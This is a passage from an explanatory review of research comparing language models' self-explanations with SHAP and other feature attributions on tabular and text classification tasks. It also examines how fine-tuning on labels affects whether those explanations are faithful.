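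AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues average the percentages across the three tables. With rationales, the averages are 57.2% for Gemma and 29.4% for Qwen. Random guessing among three answers would give 33%, so Qwen did no better than chance. The researchers conclude that zero-shot language models can't identify a feature's impact on the classification.

That conclusion is too strong for Gemma. Random guessing would match 27 or more of the 47 features less than once in a thousand attempts. But 47 features are too few to estimate Gemma's match rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 70%, and it is probably too narrow, because many of the bankruptcy features are ratios that share a component, such as total assets. On the same 47 features, a fine-tuned Gemma would have to match about 36 to be clearly better, unless the researcher compared the answers feature by feature.

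The benefit of rationales is also less certain than it appears from the averages. Agreement fell in four of the 12 combinations of model and table, although AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues call the improvement moderate but consistent. Across the four models, rationales added nine matches out of a possible 188. Llama's average rose from 45.6% to 47.2% even though it matched 21 features both with and without rationales, because it gained two matches on the loan table, which has the fewest features, and lost one on each of the other two.

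Random guessing may also be too weak a baseline. If most of a model's SHAP trends are positive, the model can beat the 33% expected from guessing by answering "positive" every time, with no information about its own behavior. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues recommend measures that correct for this, such as Cohen's kappa, but report their own results as plain percentages.

The rule for turning SHAP values into directions uses correlation, which measures how steady a trend is but not how large it is. If a feature's SHAP values rise evenly from −0.001 to +0.001, the correlation is close to 1 and the rule labels the feature positive, although it barely moves the prediction. A model that sensibly answered "neutral" would be marked wrong. Conversely, a feature that raises the prediction at both very low and very high values could have a large effect but a correlation near zero. With 250 rows, a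 feature with no real trend would also land outside the neutral range by chance about 11% of the time.

These problems can't explain all the disagreement. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues sorted the features by SHAP importance and found many wrong answers even among each model's top three features, where effects should be largest.

### General knowledge and the wording of the question

Because the feature prompt didn't mention any row or prediction, a model could answer it from general knowledge of business. The data from the December study could be used to check this by comparing Gemma's answers with Llama's SHAP trends. If the answers matched Llama's trends as closely as Gemma's own, they would contain no information specific to Gemma, and their match with Gemma's trends would show only that both models use the features in the usual way.

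The wording of the question may have caused some of the errors. "Positive" was supposed to mean that a feature made the positive class, in this case bankruptcy, more likely, but a model could easily take it to mean good for the company. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues plot the most important bankruptcy feature for Qwen and for Mistral. Both models labelled their feature's impact positive, while its SHAP values fell steeply as the feature's value rose. Misreading "positive" would produce this pattern for a measure of financial health, such as profit relative to assets. Without a rationale, Qwen matched only three of the 20 bankruptcy features, when guessing would match six or seven. Asking whether a higher value makes bankruptcy more likely would remove the ambiguity.

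### Do feature names drive the answers?

AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues instead suspect that the models answer from associations with words in the feature names, such as "cash" or "liabilities", and not from the relationships that SHAP picks up. To reduce this bias, they suggest replacing the names in the prompts with labels such as *f*₁ and *f*₂, then restoring the real names for human readers.

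Replacing feature names with labels such as *f*₇ would not test the hypothesis with this feature prompt, which contains a feature's name but no values. The model would have no information about the feature, so its answers would fall to chance whether or not the original names had misled it.

Anonymous names would also change the predictions that the explanations are supposed to describe. In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested five much larger models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on predicting numbers from 20 scientific tables. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average. With five solved examples in the prompt, adding the real variable names raised the median R² by 0.343, compared with 0.046 when the same names were attached to the wrong features. With 100 examples,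 the real names added only 0.04, because the models could learn most of the pattern from the numbers.

Ma and colleagues also designed tasks in which the inputs' names were the only clue to what each input did. In one, the models predicted how far a beam would bend from its width and depth. Depth matters much more, but width and depth were equal in every example, so the models couldn't learn this from the examples. Swapping the two names reversed the predicted relationship in 68.6% of 2,500 paired tests across 25 such tasks. When neutral descriptions replaced the names, the models favored neither input.

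Names therefore influence predictions as well as explanations, at least in these models, but they do not always help. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) notes that in *TabLLM*'s test on Credit-g, a table of loan applicants, the version with the original feature names scored 0.13 lower than one with only the values, although the values-only version also dropped the surrounding template. In a zero-shot prompt, which contains no examples, a model has little except the names from which to infer what the numbers mean, so an explanation that follows the names could be an accurate account of the prediction. The hypothesis of AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues requires, more specifically, that names affect the explanations differently from the predictions.

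A researcher could test this by swapping the names of two similar features, such as open accounts and total accounts, in a complete loan application and asking the model to explain its prediction. If the SHAP values and the explanation both moved with the names, the explanation would still describe the model correctly. If only the explanation moved, the hypothesis would be right.

Explanations can be wrong even when the feature names carry no meaning. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 artificial tasks, each with two numerical features and 60 labelled points arranged in patterns such as spirals and checkerboards. They asked the model to label new points and state the rule it had used. In six tasks, both the labels and the rule matched the true pattern. In another four, the labels mostly matched but the rule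 didn't, and in the remaining ten, neither did.

Garnelo and Czarnecki compared the model's rules with the data and did not compute SHAP values. The clearest evidence of a bad self-explanation comes from the four tasks where the labels were good but the rule was wrong, because a rule that doesn't fit the data can't describe labels that do. In the ten tasks where both failed, the rule might still have matched the model's own mistakes. On these two-feature tasks, the model's labels agreed on 91.6% of the points with those of a Gaussian process, a statistical method that here predicted mainly from nearby examples. If the model works this way, an accurate explanation would identify the examples that a new point resembled and might not rank the features.

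### Comparison with LightGBM

Both studies by AlMarri's group also compared the language models' SHAP values with those of LightGBM. In the December study, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) averaged 0.042 on bankruptcies, 0.148 on loans and −0.186 on licences. The language models and LightGBM agreed on the direction of the effect for 55% to 60% of features, compared with 50% expected by chance.

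These correlations show no sign of agreement, but they can't rule out moderate agreement. Two unrelated rankings of 15 to 21 features can easily have a τ of 0.3 or −0.3. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues report 12 values, from −0.352 to 0.276, and none is clearly different from zero.

Some disagreement was inevitable, because the language models predicted much worse than a trained LightGBM model usually does. The researchers measured accuracy by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. On the licence table, Llama scored 0.439 and Qwen 0.433, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Llama's explanations still matched nine of its own 15 SHAP trends there, more than any other model's, so a model can describe its own tendencies fairly well even when they are wrong.

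In the October study, LightGBM, trained on about 317,000 loans, reached a ROC-AUC of 0.73. The language models, which were given no solved examples, reached 0.67 (Gemma-2-9B), 0.65 (Llama-3.1-8B) and 0.61 (Qwen-2.5-7B). Averaging the predictions of Gemma and LightGBM gave 0.70, which is lower than LightGBM's score alone.

AlMarri and colleagues nevertheless found what they call a strong overlap in the most important features. This seems to conflict with the December study, in which Gemma's correlation with LightGBM on the loan data was 0.000. The published importance scores, five of which are in the table below, help explain the difference.

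| Feature | LightGBM | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-grade | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.004 |
| Grade | 0.013 | 0.079 | 0.065 | 0.025 |
| Annual income | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.014 |
| Interest rate | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.005 |
| Loan term | 0.023 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |

LendingClub gave each loan a grade from A to G and a sub-grade from A1 to G5. A loan with sub-grade B3 always has grade B, so the grade adds no information beyond the sub-grade. LightGBM relied mostly on the sub-grade, and its score for the grade was only 0.013, the lowest of the ten that AlMarri and colleagues publish for that model. All three language models gave the grade their highest score. Comparing the rankings shows a large disagreement, though both columns record the lender's own assessment of risk.

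Over those ten features, LightGBM and Gemma rank 21 pairs of features in the same order and 20 in the opposite order, and the rest are tied, so τ is about 0.02. If grade and sub-grade are combined, the resulting feature ranks first for both models and τ rises to 0.28. One redundant column accounts for much of the apparent disagreement, as the theory of correlated features would suggest. A correlation of 0.28 over nine features is still weak evidence of agreement. Loan term, for example, is important for LightGBM but hardly at all for Gemma.

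Unrealistic inputs also affect how SHAP divides importance between grade and sub-grade. When SHAP replaces the grade but keeps the sub-grade, Gemma may receive an application with grade E and sub-grade B3, so part of the SHAP value for grade reflects how Gemma handles this contradiction.

Higher interest rates raised LightGBM's estimate of repayment but lowered the estimates of all three language models. The language models' results match the familiar association between high rates and risky borrowers. LightGBM's counterintuitive result may come from the same overlap between features, because LendingClub set rates largely by sub-grade, which LightGBM had already taken into account.

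The October study also compared self-explanations with SHAP values, but it reports results for only two features. For sub-grade, all three language models stated a direction that matched the SHAP trend. For the debt-to-income ratio, all three stated that higher debts made repayment less likely. Gemma's SHAP values contradicted this for high ratios, which raised its estimate of repayment. AlMarri and colleagues also had the models write an explanation with each prediction, but they don't report how often these explanations matched the SHAP values for the same applicant. Neither study therefore measures how accurately a model explains individual decisions.

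### Evidence from text and medical records

*Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023) had already compared individual explanations more closely, using text. The researchers had ChatGPT classify 100 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and score the importance of every word. They compared these scores with LIME and occlusion attributions of ChatGPT's predictions, but not with SHAP values. Occlusion removes one word at a time and records the change in the model's stated confidence.

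The self-explanations did about as well as the attributions in tests that removed important words. When ChatGPT gave its prediction first, removing words in the order of its own scores lowered its confidence by 0.27 on average, the same as for LIME and more than the 0.20 for occlusion. But the three methods agreed poorly about which words mattered. Huang and colleagues suggest that their tests may have been too weak to tell good explanations from bad ones, or that all three methods were mediocre. Low agreement with an attribution method therefore didn't mean that the self-explanation was worse.

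Huang and colleagues also found that asking ChatGPT for an explanation changed its predictions, a problem that affects the later work on tables. ChatGPT classified 92% of the sentences correctly when it gave only a prediction, 88% when it explained itself afterwards and 85% when it explained itself first. Huang and colleagues therefore computed the attributions with the same prompt that produced the word scores. In the December study of financial data, the SHAP values came from a prompt that asked only for a probability. That is acceptable for a general question about a feature, but a study of individual explanations would need to use the same prompt for the SHAP values and the explanations.

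The other problem is that models round the numbers they write. ChatGPT wrote its confidence as a number such as 0.9, and removing a single word often left that number unchanged. The models in both financial studies also wrote their probabilities as text. If a model tends to answer in steps of 0.05, a feature with a small effect will sometimes appear to have no effect and sometimes a large one. With open models, researchers can avoid this by reading the probability the model assigns to each possible answer, as *TabSHAP* does.

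*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025) covered far more texts, over 100,000, but compared DeepSeek-R1's explanations with the words that mattered most to other models. Patil trained simple linear classifiers on the same kinds of text, found the words that counted most for and against each classification, and checked how many of them appeared in DeepSeek-R1's explanation. When he used the top five words from a logistic regression on news articles, explanations of correct answers mentioned 53% of the supporting words and 15% of the opposing words. For incorrect answers, the figures were 47% and 25%.

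Patil concludes that explanations of wrong answers tend to cite misleading evidence. Some of this tendency follows automatically from his definition of evidence, because a word counts as supporting or opposing according to the class that the linear classifier chose. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 wrongly labels a favourable film review as negative and cites the word "boring", while the linear classifier correctly labels it positive. "Boring" then counts as opposing evidence, even if it was the real reason for DeepSeek-R1's mistake. A faithful explanation of a wrong answer will therefore often look worse than an explanation of a correct one.

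Patil checked whether the classifier's words mattered to DeepSeek-R1. On the news articles, accuracy was 84.8% after removing the supporting words and 85.4% after removing random words. About 7% of predictions differed between the two conditions. The words had some influence, but they are a poor substitute for attributions of DeepSeek-R1 itself.

A medical study makes a similar comparison, but its language model had been fine-tuned. Vanderbilt Health reported in July 2026 that Congning Ni, Zhijun Yin and colleagues had used GPT-4o to predict which of 2,364 cancer patients would stop their at-home medication too early. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o reached an F1 score (a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) of 87%, against 83% for the best conventional model. The researchers converted GPT-4o's written explanations into importance scores, a method they call mimic-SHAP,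 and compared those scores with the conventional model's SHAP values.

Body mass index and age ranked highest both in GPT-4o's explanations and for the conventional model. Below those, GPT-4o's explanations gave more weight to earlier illnesses, while the conventional model relied more on drugs and procedures. Mimic-SHAP summarises what GPT-4o wrote and doesn't measure which features changed its predictions. The reported results include no comparison from before fine-tuning, so the match on the top two features can't be attributed to fine-tuning.

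### Reasons for credit decisions

Accurate explanations matter particularly in lending, where declined applicants have a legal right to reasons. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Position*, examined six sets of financial rules and guidance, including those of the EU, the US and the UK, and argue that current explanation methods can't satisfy them for language models. In the US, the duty to explain adverse decisions covers more than $5 trillion of consumer credit. One of their objections is that the computation needed for exact SHAP values doubles with every additional token. A lender could instead score whole features and sample the orderings, but would have to accept some error in the reasons. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues advise lenders not to use language models for credit decisions without independently checking the explanations.

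A lender relying on Gemma's general answer about debt might tell a heavily indebted applicant that their loan was refused because of their debt. If the trend in Gemma's SHAP values is right, the debt had helped the application, and the applicant could spend a year paying it off without getting any closer to a loan.

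## Fine-tuning on labels in text classification

A lender that adapts a language model to its own loans will probably fine-tune it on labels, because it has thousands of records of who repaid but hardly any written explanations that it knows to be accurate. Text classification provides the most direct test of how such training affects a model's explanations. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Mohsen Fayyaz, Fan Yin and colleagues trained three open models on labels alone. Before and after training, they compared the words each model named as important with the words that attribution methods selected.

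The models were Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, which are small and dated by the standards of 2026. The original version of the study trained them for five epochs, or passes through the training data. The revised version, from October 2024, trained them for ten and reached different conclusions.

### How the experiment worked

The main dataset, e-SNLI, contains pairs of sentences, and the model has to decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. In one pair, five children chase a ball in the first sentence and ten children are playing in the second. The correct label is contradiction, and human annotators marked "five" and "ten" as the words that support it. Llama-3-8B named "children" and "playing". GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers tested but didn't fine-tune, named "children" and "ten".

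Another dataset, MedicalBios, contains short biographies of people in five medical occupations, and the model has to identify each person's occupation. The revision added FEVER, in which a model checks claims against evidence. For e-SNLI, Fayyaz and colleagues fine-tuned the models with LoRA on 5,000 labelled pairs, which didn't include the annotators' words.

To get an explanation, the researchers gave the model the text and a label and asked for the most important words. In some prompts they left the number of words open. In others they asked for as many words as the annotators had marked, or for a fixed share of the text, such as 20% on e-SNLI. For e-SNLI, they asked which words were most relevant to understanding the relationship between the two sentences, not which had led to the model's own prediction. A model could answer that question well without any information about how it classifies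 text.

The researchers computed attributions with three methods that read the model's internals. Attention scores show how heavily the model weights each word while processing the text. Saliency is the gradient with respect to each word's numerical representation, and Input×Gradient multiplies that gradient by the representation. None of these is SHAP. In a linear model, Input×Gradient gives the same scores as SHAP with a baseline of zero, but language models are far from linear, so the study can't show whether explanations moved closer to SHAP values.

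The researchers used F1 to measure how well each list of words matched the annotators' words, penalising both missed and extra words. On the pair about the children, GPT-4 Turbo's F1 is 50 out of 100 and Llama-3's is 0. The researchers also masked the listed words in the text and recorded the flip rate.

### Overlap with human annotations

Before fine-tuning, the three models' accuracy on e-SNLI was close to the 33% expected from guessing. But when the prompt asked for as many words as the annotators had marked, the models' words matched the annotators' with F1 scores of about 45 to 47, compared with 27 for random words. The researchers supplied the correct label when they measured this overlap, so the models could name sensible words for a label even if they would not have chosen it themselves.

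After five epochs of training Llama-2 on e-SNLI, saliency and Input×Gradient attributions overlapped 8 to 10 points more with the words annotators chose. The overlap for the words the model itself named changed by between −1.5 and +2.3 points, depending on the prompt. The attributions improved because, as the model learned to classify the sentence pairs, its output came to depend on words such as "five" and "ten", and gradients measure that dependence directly.

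The revised version reports a much larger split. On e-SNLI, the F1 of the words that Llama-3-8B named fell from 43.07 to 30.03, while that of Input×Gradient rose from 44.59 to 49.22. Random words scored not far below 30 in the original version. In that version, however, more of the named words' overlap scores rose than fell, and the short prompt that specified the annotators' word count showed the largest gains.

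Llama-3's overlap with annotators may have dropped because ten epochs of answering with a single label made the model worse at following other instructions, including a request to list words. Asking the fine-tuned model to list words for an unrelated purpose, such as all the nouns in a sentence, would test this. The drop would be an improvement if the model relied on unexpected words and had begun to report them, but this explanation is less simple and unlikely, because Input×Gradient's overlap with the annotators' words rose while that of the words the model named fell.

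The abstracts of the two versions give quite different impressions. According to the original abstract, prompted explanations match human annotations better than attributions do, and fine-tuning makes both kinds of explanation more faithful. The revised abstract emphasises that fine-tuning improved the match with human annotations for attributions but not for prompted explanations. A reader of only the original could reasonably have concluded that fine-tuning on labels makes a model explain itself better.

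### Flip rates when a model gives one answer

The claim about faithfulness is based on flip rates, which rose steeply on e-SNLI. In the revised version, masking the words that Mistral-7B named changed 1.00% of its predictions before fine-tuning and 16.33% afterwards. For the words that saliency selected, the rate rose from 0.00% to 50.00%. Masking random words changed 27.00% of the fine-tuned model's predictions, so even after this increase, the words Mistral named were less important to its predictions than words picked at random.

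The flip rates were near zero before training because the model gave almost every pair the same label, whichever words were missing. Even an accurate explanation, that the sentences made no difference to the label, would have had a flip rate of about zero. Mistral's rise from 1% to 16% is therefore not evidence that its explanations were bad before training or that they improved.

Masking every word in the text shows roughly how high the flip rate can go. With no words left, the model tends to give one default label, so the flip rate is about 1 − *p*, where *p* is the share of the original predictions that already had that label. The limit is about 2% for a model that originally gave the default label 98% of the time, and about 67% for one that spread its predictions evenly over three labels. Fayyaz and colleagues ran this check in the original version, and the results fit the calculation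 well. The table shows the percentage of e-SNLI predictions that changed, before and after five epochs of fine-tuning.

| Words masked | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 1.3 → 32.7 | 1.0 → 45.0 | 24.7 → 36.7 |
| Words the model named | 2.3 → 40.3 | 1.0 → 60.3 | 22.7 → 51.3 |
| Words saliency selected | 3.0 → 51.0 | 2.4 → 59.7 | 29.3 → 60.0 |
| Words annotators marked | 4.0 → 49.7 | 2.0 → 60.0 | 31.7 → 62.0 |
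| All words | 2.3 → 66.3 | 0.3 → 63.0 | 69.7 → 77.3 |

For Mistral, the flip rate rose by 38 points for the named words and by 31 for random words. Most of the gain came from the model's predictions starting to depend on the sentences at all. The named words' remaining advantage over random ones is 7.7 points, which is borderline with 300 test pairs.

Llama-3 is a better case for measuring change because its predictions already depended on the text before fine-tuning. Masking the words it named then changed slightly fewer predictions than masking random words. After fine-tuning, masking the named words changed more predictions than masking random words, by almost 15 points. This is the study's best evidence that label fine-tuning can bring a model's explanations closer to what drives its predictions.

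Even this gain doesn't show that Llama-3 learned to describe itself, since the words it named may have stayed the same while its predictions came to depend on them. A researcher could check by masking the words the model named before training and seeing how the fine-tuned model's predictions change. If masking the old words changed predictions as often as masking the new ones, the gain came from the model's changed predictions rather than from better explanations. In the original version, when the lists were limited to the same number of words, masking the annotators' words changed more predictions than masking the model's in every case. Since the annotators knew nothing about the model, its own account gave no sign of special knowledge of how it worked.

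Fayyaz and colleagues think that the untuned models attended to the instructions in the prompt and ignored the sentences. When they used saliency to select words from the instructions as well as the sentences, masking the selected words changed 97% of Mistral's predictions and all of Llama-2's. These figures are hard to interpret because masking the instructions can remove the task description and the names of the permitted answers, which would change almost any model's response.

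The researchers recommend fine-tuning a model before testing the faithfulness of its explanations. This makes the test more informative, but it doesn't help measure the effect of fine-tuning, because the score from before fine-tuning remains unusable. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan had already proposed measures that account for each model's baseline performance. At a minimum, a study should report the rates for random words and for all words next to every flip rate, as the original version does.

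### Attributions compared with named words

*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) cites the study as evidence that attributions are more faithful than prompted explanations. That is true on average for the fine-tuned models, but the advantage varies a lot in size. The original version averaged flip rates over lists of one to ten words. On e-SNLI, Mistral's average was 50.9% for saliency and 40.9% for the words the model named, compared with 52.5% and 48.0% for Llama-3 and 53.7% and 53.9% for Llama-2. On the biographies, the two averages were within four points of each other for all three models.

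Some of saliency's advantage comes from the number of words masked. An attribution method can always supply ten words, but a language model may give fewer or list words that aren't in the text. When the researchers asked for ten words on e-SNLI, the fine-tuned Mistral gave 8.2 usable ones on average. When the models listed too many, the researchers cut the lists to the permitted length. For one prompt, Mistral's flip rate was 35% with this limit and 55% without it. The flip rate therefore partly measures how well a model follows instructions about length.

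Masking can also change a prediction because it leaves gaps in the sentence. Random masking changed a third or more of the fine-tuned models' predictions on e-SNLI, and the gaps probably caused some of those changes. The comparison with random words corrects for this effect only partly, because removing "not" damages a sentence differently from removing "the".

### Falling flip rates on the biographies

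On MedicalBios, fine-tuning lowered the flip rates. In the original version, the rate fell from 30.7% to 17.7% for the words Mistral named and from 50.0% to 23.9% for saliency. If a higher flip rate means a more faithful explanation, both kinds of explanation became less faithful, although the models' accuracy on this dataset improved slightly.

The other baselines suggest instead that the fine-tuned model can classify a biography from fewer of its many clues. The rate for the annotators' words also fell, from 60.2% to 21.2%, although those words had not changed. Masking the whole biography still changed 84% of Mistral's predictions after fine-tuning, so the model had not stopped using the text. If a surgeon's biography mentions surgical training, a surgical qualification and work in neurosurgery units, a well-trained model can answer "surgeon" even when two of the three are masked.

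Flip rates also don't measure changes in confidence that leave the answer the same. Suppose an untuned model gives "surgeon" a probability of 0.55 and "physician" 0.45, and masking the word "surgical" moves 0.15 from "surgeon" to "physician", which flips the prediction. If the fine-tuned model starts with "surgeon" at 0.90, the same loss leaves it at 0.75 and the prediction doesn't change. Recording the change in probability would have shown that "surgical" had the same effect in both models, and so that an explanation naming it was equally accurate for both.

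Mistral's rates before and after fine-tuning also cover different sets of biographies. Judging by the percentages, there were 88 biographies before and 113 afterwards, probably because the untuned model sometimes gave an answer that wasn't one of the five occupations. Excluding those cases is sensible. The difference between the sets is too small to account for the whole fall.

### The missing comparison

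Fayyaz and colleagues had two lists of words for the same texts, one named by the model and one selected using its attributions. They compared each list with the annotators' words and with the results of masking, but they did not measure the overlap between the two lists, which is the comparison most relevant to whether self-explanations agree with feature-importance methods.

The published scores compare the model's named words and the Input×Gradient words with the annotators' words, so they can't be used to calculate how much the two lists overlap. If the annotators marked four words in a sentence, the model could name two of them and two others, while Input×Gradient selected the remaining two and two different unmarked words. Both lists would have an F1 of 50 but share no words. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3's named words and its Input×Gradient words scored 43 and 45 against the annotators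 in the revised version, but the two lists could have been almost identical or almost entirely different.

After fine-tuning, the scores were 30 and 49. Lists with such different scores can't have fully agreed. Without a measurement from before training, nobody can tell whether agreement rose or fell, though the divergence in scores makes a fall more likely, at least for this model and dataset.

### Why labels don't reward accurate explanations

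Label fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights, θ, to minimise a loss such as

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where *x* is the text of a training example and *y* is its correct label. The loss is low when the model gives the correct labels high probabilities. The question "which words mattered?" doesn't appear in the formula, and neither does the model's answer to it.

Two models that assign the same label probabilities have the same loss, even if one explains its predictions by naming the words that changed them and the other names words that merely sound relevant. Training on labels therefore does not favour the model with the accurate explanations.

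Explanations can still change, because the model uses many of the same parameters to classify a text and to talk about it. They might improve, since a model that has learned what distinguishes a surgeon's biography from a nurse's may use that knowledge when it explains its answer. Some models trained only on choices could later report how heavily they had weighed each factor. But explanations can also get worse, as with the words Llama-3 named, and the training loss doesn't measure their quality.

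Later experiments mostly fit this argument. No study appears to have repeated the whole experiment on newer models, but *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) included a label-only control. In that control, the faithfulness of explanations fell in 12 of 18 settings and rose by more than 0.01 in only two. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, trained models to state whether an answer depended on information in the prompt, such as a user's suggestion. Accuracy rose well above chance when the training statements were correct, but stayed at chance when the researchers shuffled the same statements among the examples, so learning the form of an explanation wasn't enough to make it accurate.

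Training on answers can also harm step-by-step reasoning. In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on question-answering datasets, most of which had no reasoning steps. They had the models write out their reasoning, cut it off after 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps, and asked for the final answer. If the answer stays the same, the missing steps probably had little influence on it.

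After training on medical exam questions or everyday reasoning questions, Llama-3's answers generally stayed the same more often, so its written reasoning mattered less to its answers. This is close to what the model was trained to do, since it had practised answering without any reasoning. The reasoning also got worse in some cases. For a patient with eye pain, the original model considered the man's age, job and contact lenses, while the fine-tuned model repeated at step after step that the condition was serious and needed immediate attention.

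Fine-tuning had little effect on this measure for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. That is not necessarily reassuring, because GPT-4's answers on most of the datasets hardly depended on its written reasoning even before fine-tuning.

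## Fine-tuning on tabular data and on SHAP reports

Fayyaz and colleagues collected explanations before and after fine-tuning but computed no SHAP values. Several teams working with tabular data have computed SHAP-style attributions for fine-tuned models without asking those models to explain their predictions. Others use a language model to describe a different model's SHAP values. The description can match SHAP almost perfectly because the prompt contains those values.

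### Attributions of a fine-tuned tabular model

*TabSHAP* fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, on two public datasets. Adult Income has 14 features for each of 48,842 people, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Heart Disease has 1,025 records with 13 features.

Each row becomes a line such as "age:50 workclass:private". To hide a feature, the method deletes its name and value without replacing them. It then takes the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens, adds up those that stand for the same answer, such as "Yes" and "yes", and rescales the totals to sum to 1.

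The method doesn't divide up the probability itself, as ordinary SHAP would. It measures how closely the model's answer with only the features in *S* visible matches its answer with all of them:

$$v(S) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{JSD}(P_{\text{full}} \,\|\, P_S)}{\ln 2}$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and ln 2 for distributions with no overlap. The similarity *v* therefore runs from 1 down to 0. For each row, the method tries up to 800 subsets of the features, including every subset that omits exactly one feature. A feature's score is the average similarity over the subsets that contain it, minus the average over those that don't. Finally, the method shifts the scores so that the lowest is 0 and scales them to sum to 1.

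These scores aren't strictly SHAP values. The Shapley formula gives extra weight to very small and very large subsets, while *TabSHAP* mostly samples subsets with equal probability, which brings its scores closer to the Banzhaf value, another measure from game theory. The scores also don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.80 that someone has a high income. If deleting education lowers this to 0.60, the similarity is 0.97, and if deleting occupation raises it to 0.95, the similarity is 0.96. The two features look about equally important, although they push the prediction in opposite directions. A researcher could use such scores to check whether a self-explanation names the right features, but not whether it gives the right direction for their effects.

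To test faithfulness, the researchers deleted up to ten features from each row, starting with the most important, and tracked the probability of the model's original answer. The probability fell faster when they followed *TabSHAP*'s ranking than when they deleted features at random or by XGBoost's SHAP values. The paper plots these results but doesn't quantify the differences. Some advantage over XGBoost's ranking is unsurprising, because that ranking describes a different model and *TabSHAP*, like the test, scores features by deleting them. The advantage over random deletion is better evidence that the highly ranked features affected the language model's output.

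On Adult Income, the language model's feature ranking had a Spearman correlation of about 0.65 with XGBoost's. Capital gains and marital status were important in both models. The language model gave more weight to occupation and education, and XGBoost gave more to hours worked per week. With only 14 features, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.9.

The difference between this figure and the near-zero correlations that AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues found without fine-tuning may not be due to fine-tuning, because the two studies used different tables, language models, attribution methods and correlation measures. Researchers have also used Adult Income for decades, so the model may have learned which of the dataset's features matter before any fine-tuning. *TabSHAP* reports attributions only for the fine-tuned model and doesn't examine self-explanations.

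### Explanations from fine-tuned models

TAP-GPT, described in *Tabular LLMs for Interpretable Few-Shot Alzheimer's Disease Prediction with Multimodal Biomedical Data*, does write explanations. Kearney, Yang and colleagues (2026) built it from TableGPT2, a 7-billion-parameter language model designed for tables. They fine-tuned it on labels to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from people with normal cognition, using brain scans and other clinical measurements. On scans of tau, a protein linked to the disease, fine-tuning raised the F1 score from 0.48 to 0.68. To get explanations, they asked the fine-tuned model to think step by step and return a diagnosis, its reasoning and a confidence score.

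Kearney and colleagues read these explanations and judged them against what doctors know about the disease. Many cited sensible evidence, such as a genetic risk factor together with the pattern of tau in the brain. Some got a feature's direction wrong, citing high glucose metabolism in the brain as a sign of Alzheimer's, although the disease usually lowers it. Others gave the patient a value that belonged to someone else in the table. The researchers didn't compare the explanations with SHAP values or any other attribution.

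Reading the explanations tests whether they are plausible, but an implausible explanation can still be faithful. If TAP-GPT's predictions do treat high metabolism as a warning sign, the explanation accurately describes a bad prediction. Changing the metabolism value and rerunning the model would test this. Kearney and colleagues also conclude that the model combines several kinds of evidence because its explanations refer to them, but an explanation can mention four measurements when the prediction depends on only one.

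In the study, GPT-4.1-mini, which Kearney and colleagues did not fine-tune, ranked brain regions by their importance for diagnosing Alzheimer's. The regions it chose partly overlapped with those a lasso selected. This overlap shows that GPT-4.1-mini has some information about the disease, but it doesn't test TAP-GPT's explanations or show how TAP-GPT makes its predictions.

Some fine-tuned models produce no explanations to compare with their SHAP values. Altunhan, Kamalı and Tüzün (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Classify Pull Request—Issue Alignments*, trained CodeLlama-7B to judge whether a proposed code change fulfils the linked request. They gave it a classification head, a final layer that outputs a probability for each category instead of text. Using SHAP, they found that the code changes and the written descriptions of the change and the request had the most influence.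 These inputs are blocks of text, not columns of a table.

### The missing before-and-after study

No published study appears to have used the same table before and after fine-tuning to measure how well a language model's self-explanations agree with its own SHAP values and with those of a tree model. Separate studies have covered parts of this experiment. AlMarri and colleagues compared untuned models with LightGBM, *TabSHAP* compares a fine-tuned model with XGBoost, and the Vanderbilt team compared a fine-tuned model's explanations with a conventional model's SHAP values. Because the tables and models differ, the results can't be combined to estimate the effect of fine-tuning.

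There does not appear to be even a simpler study that compares only the two models' attributions before and after training, without self-explanations. A researcher could run *TabSHAP* on the untuned model with the same rows and subsets. At 800 subsets per row, 250 rows would take 200,000 short prompts for each version of the model. Training would probably increase agreement with the tree model, because two models that fit the same labels well usually have to rely on many of the same features, except where features duplicate each other. This is not a reason to expect the self-explanations to improve too.

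### Putting another model's SHAP values into words

Many people find a chart of SHAP values hard to read, so some developers use a language model to turn the values into sentences. A conventional model makes the prediction, and SHAP explains it.

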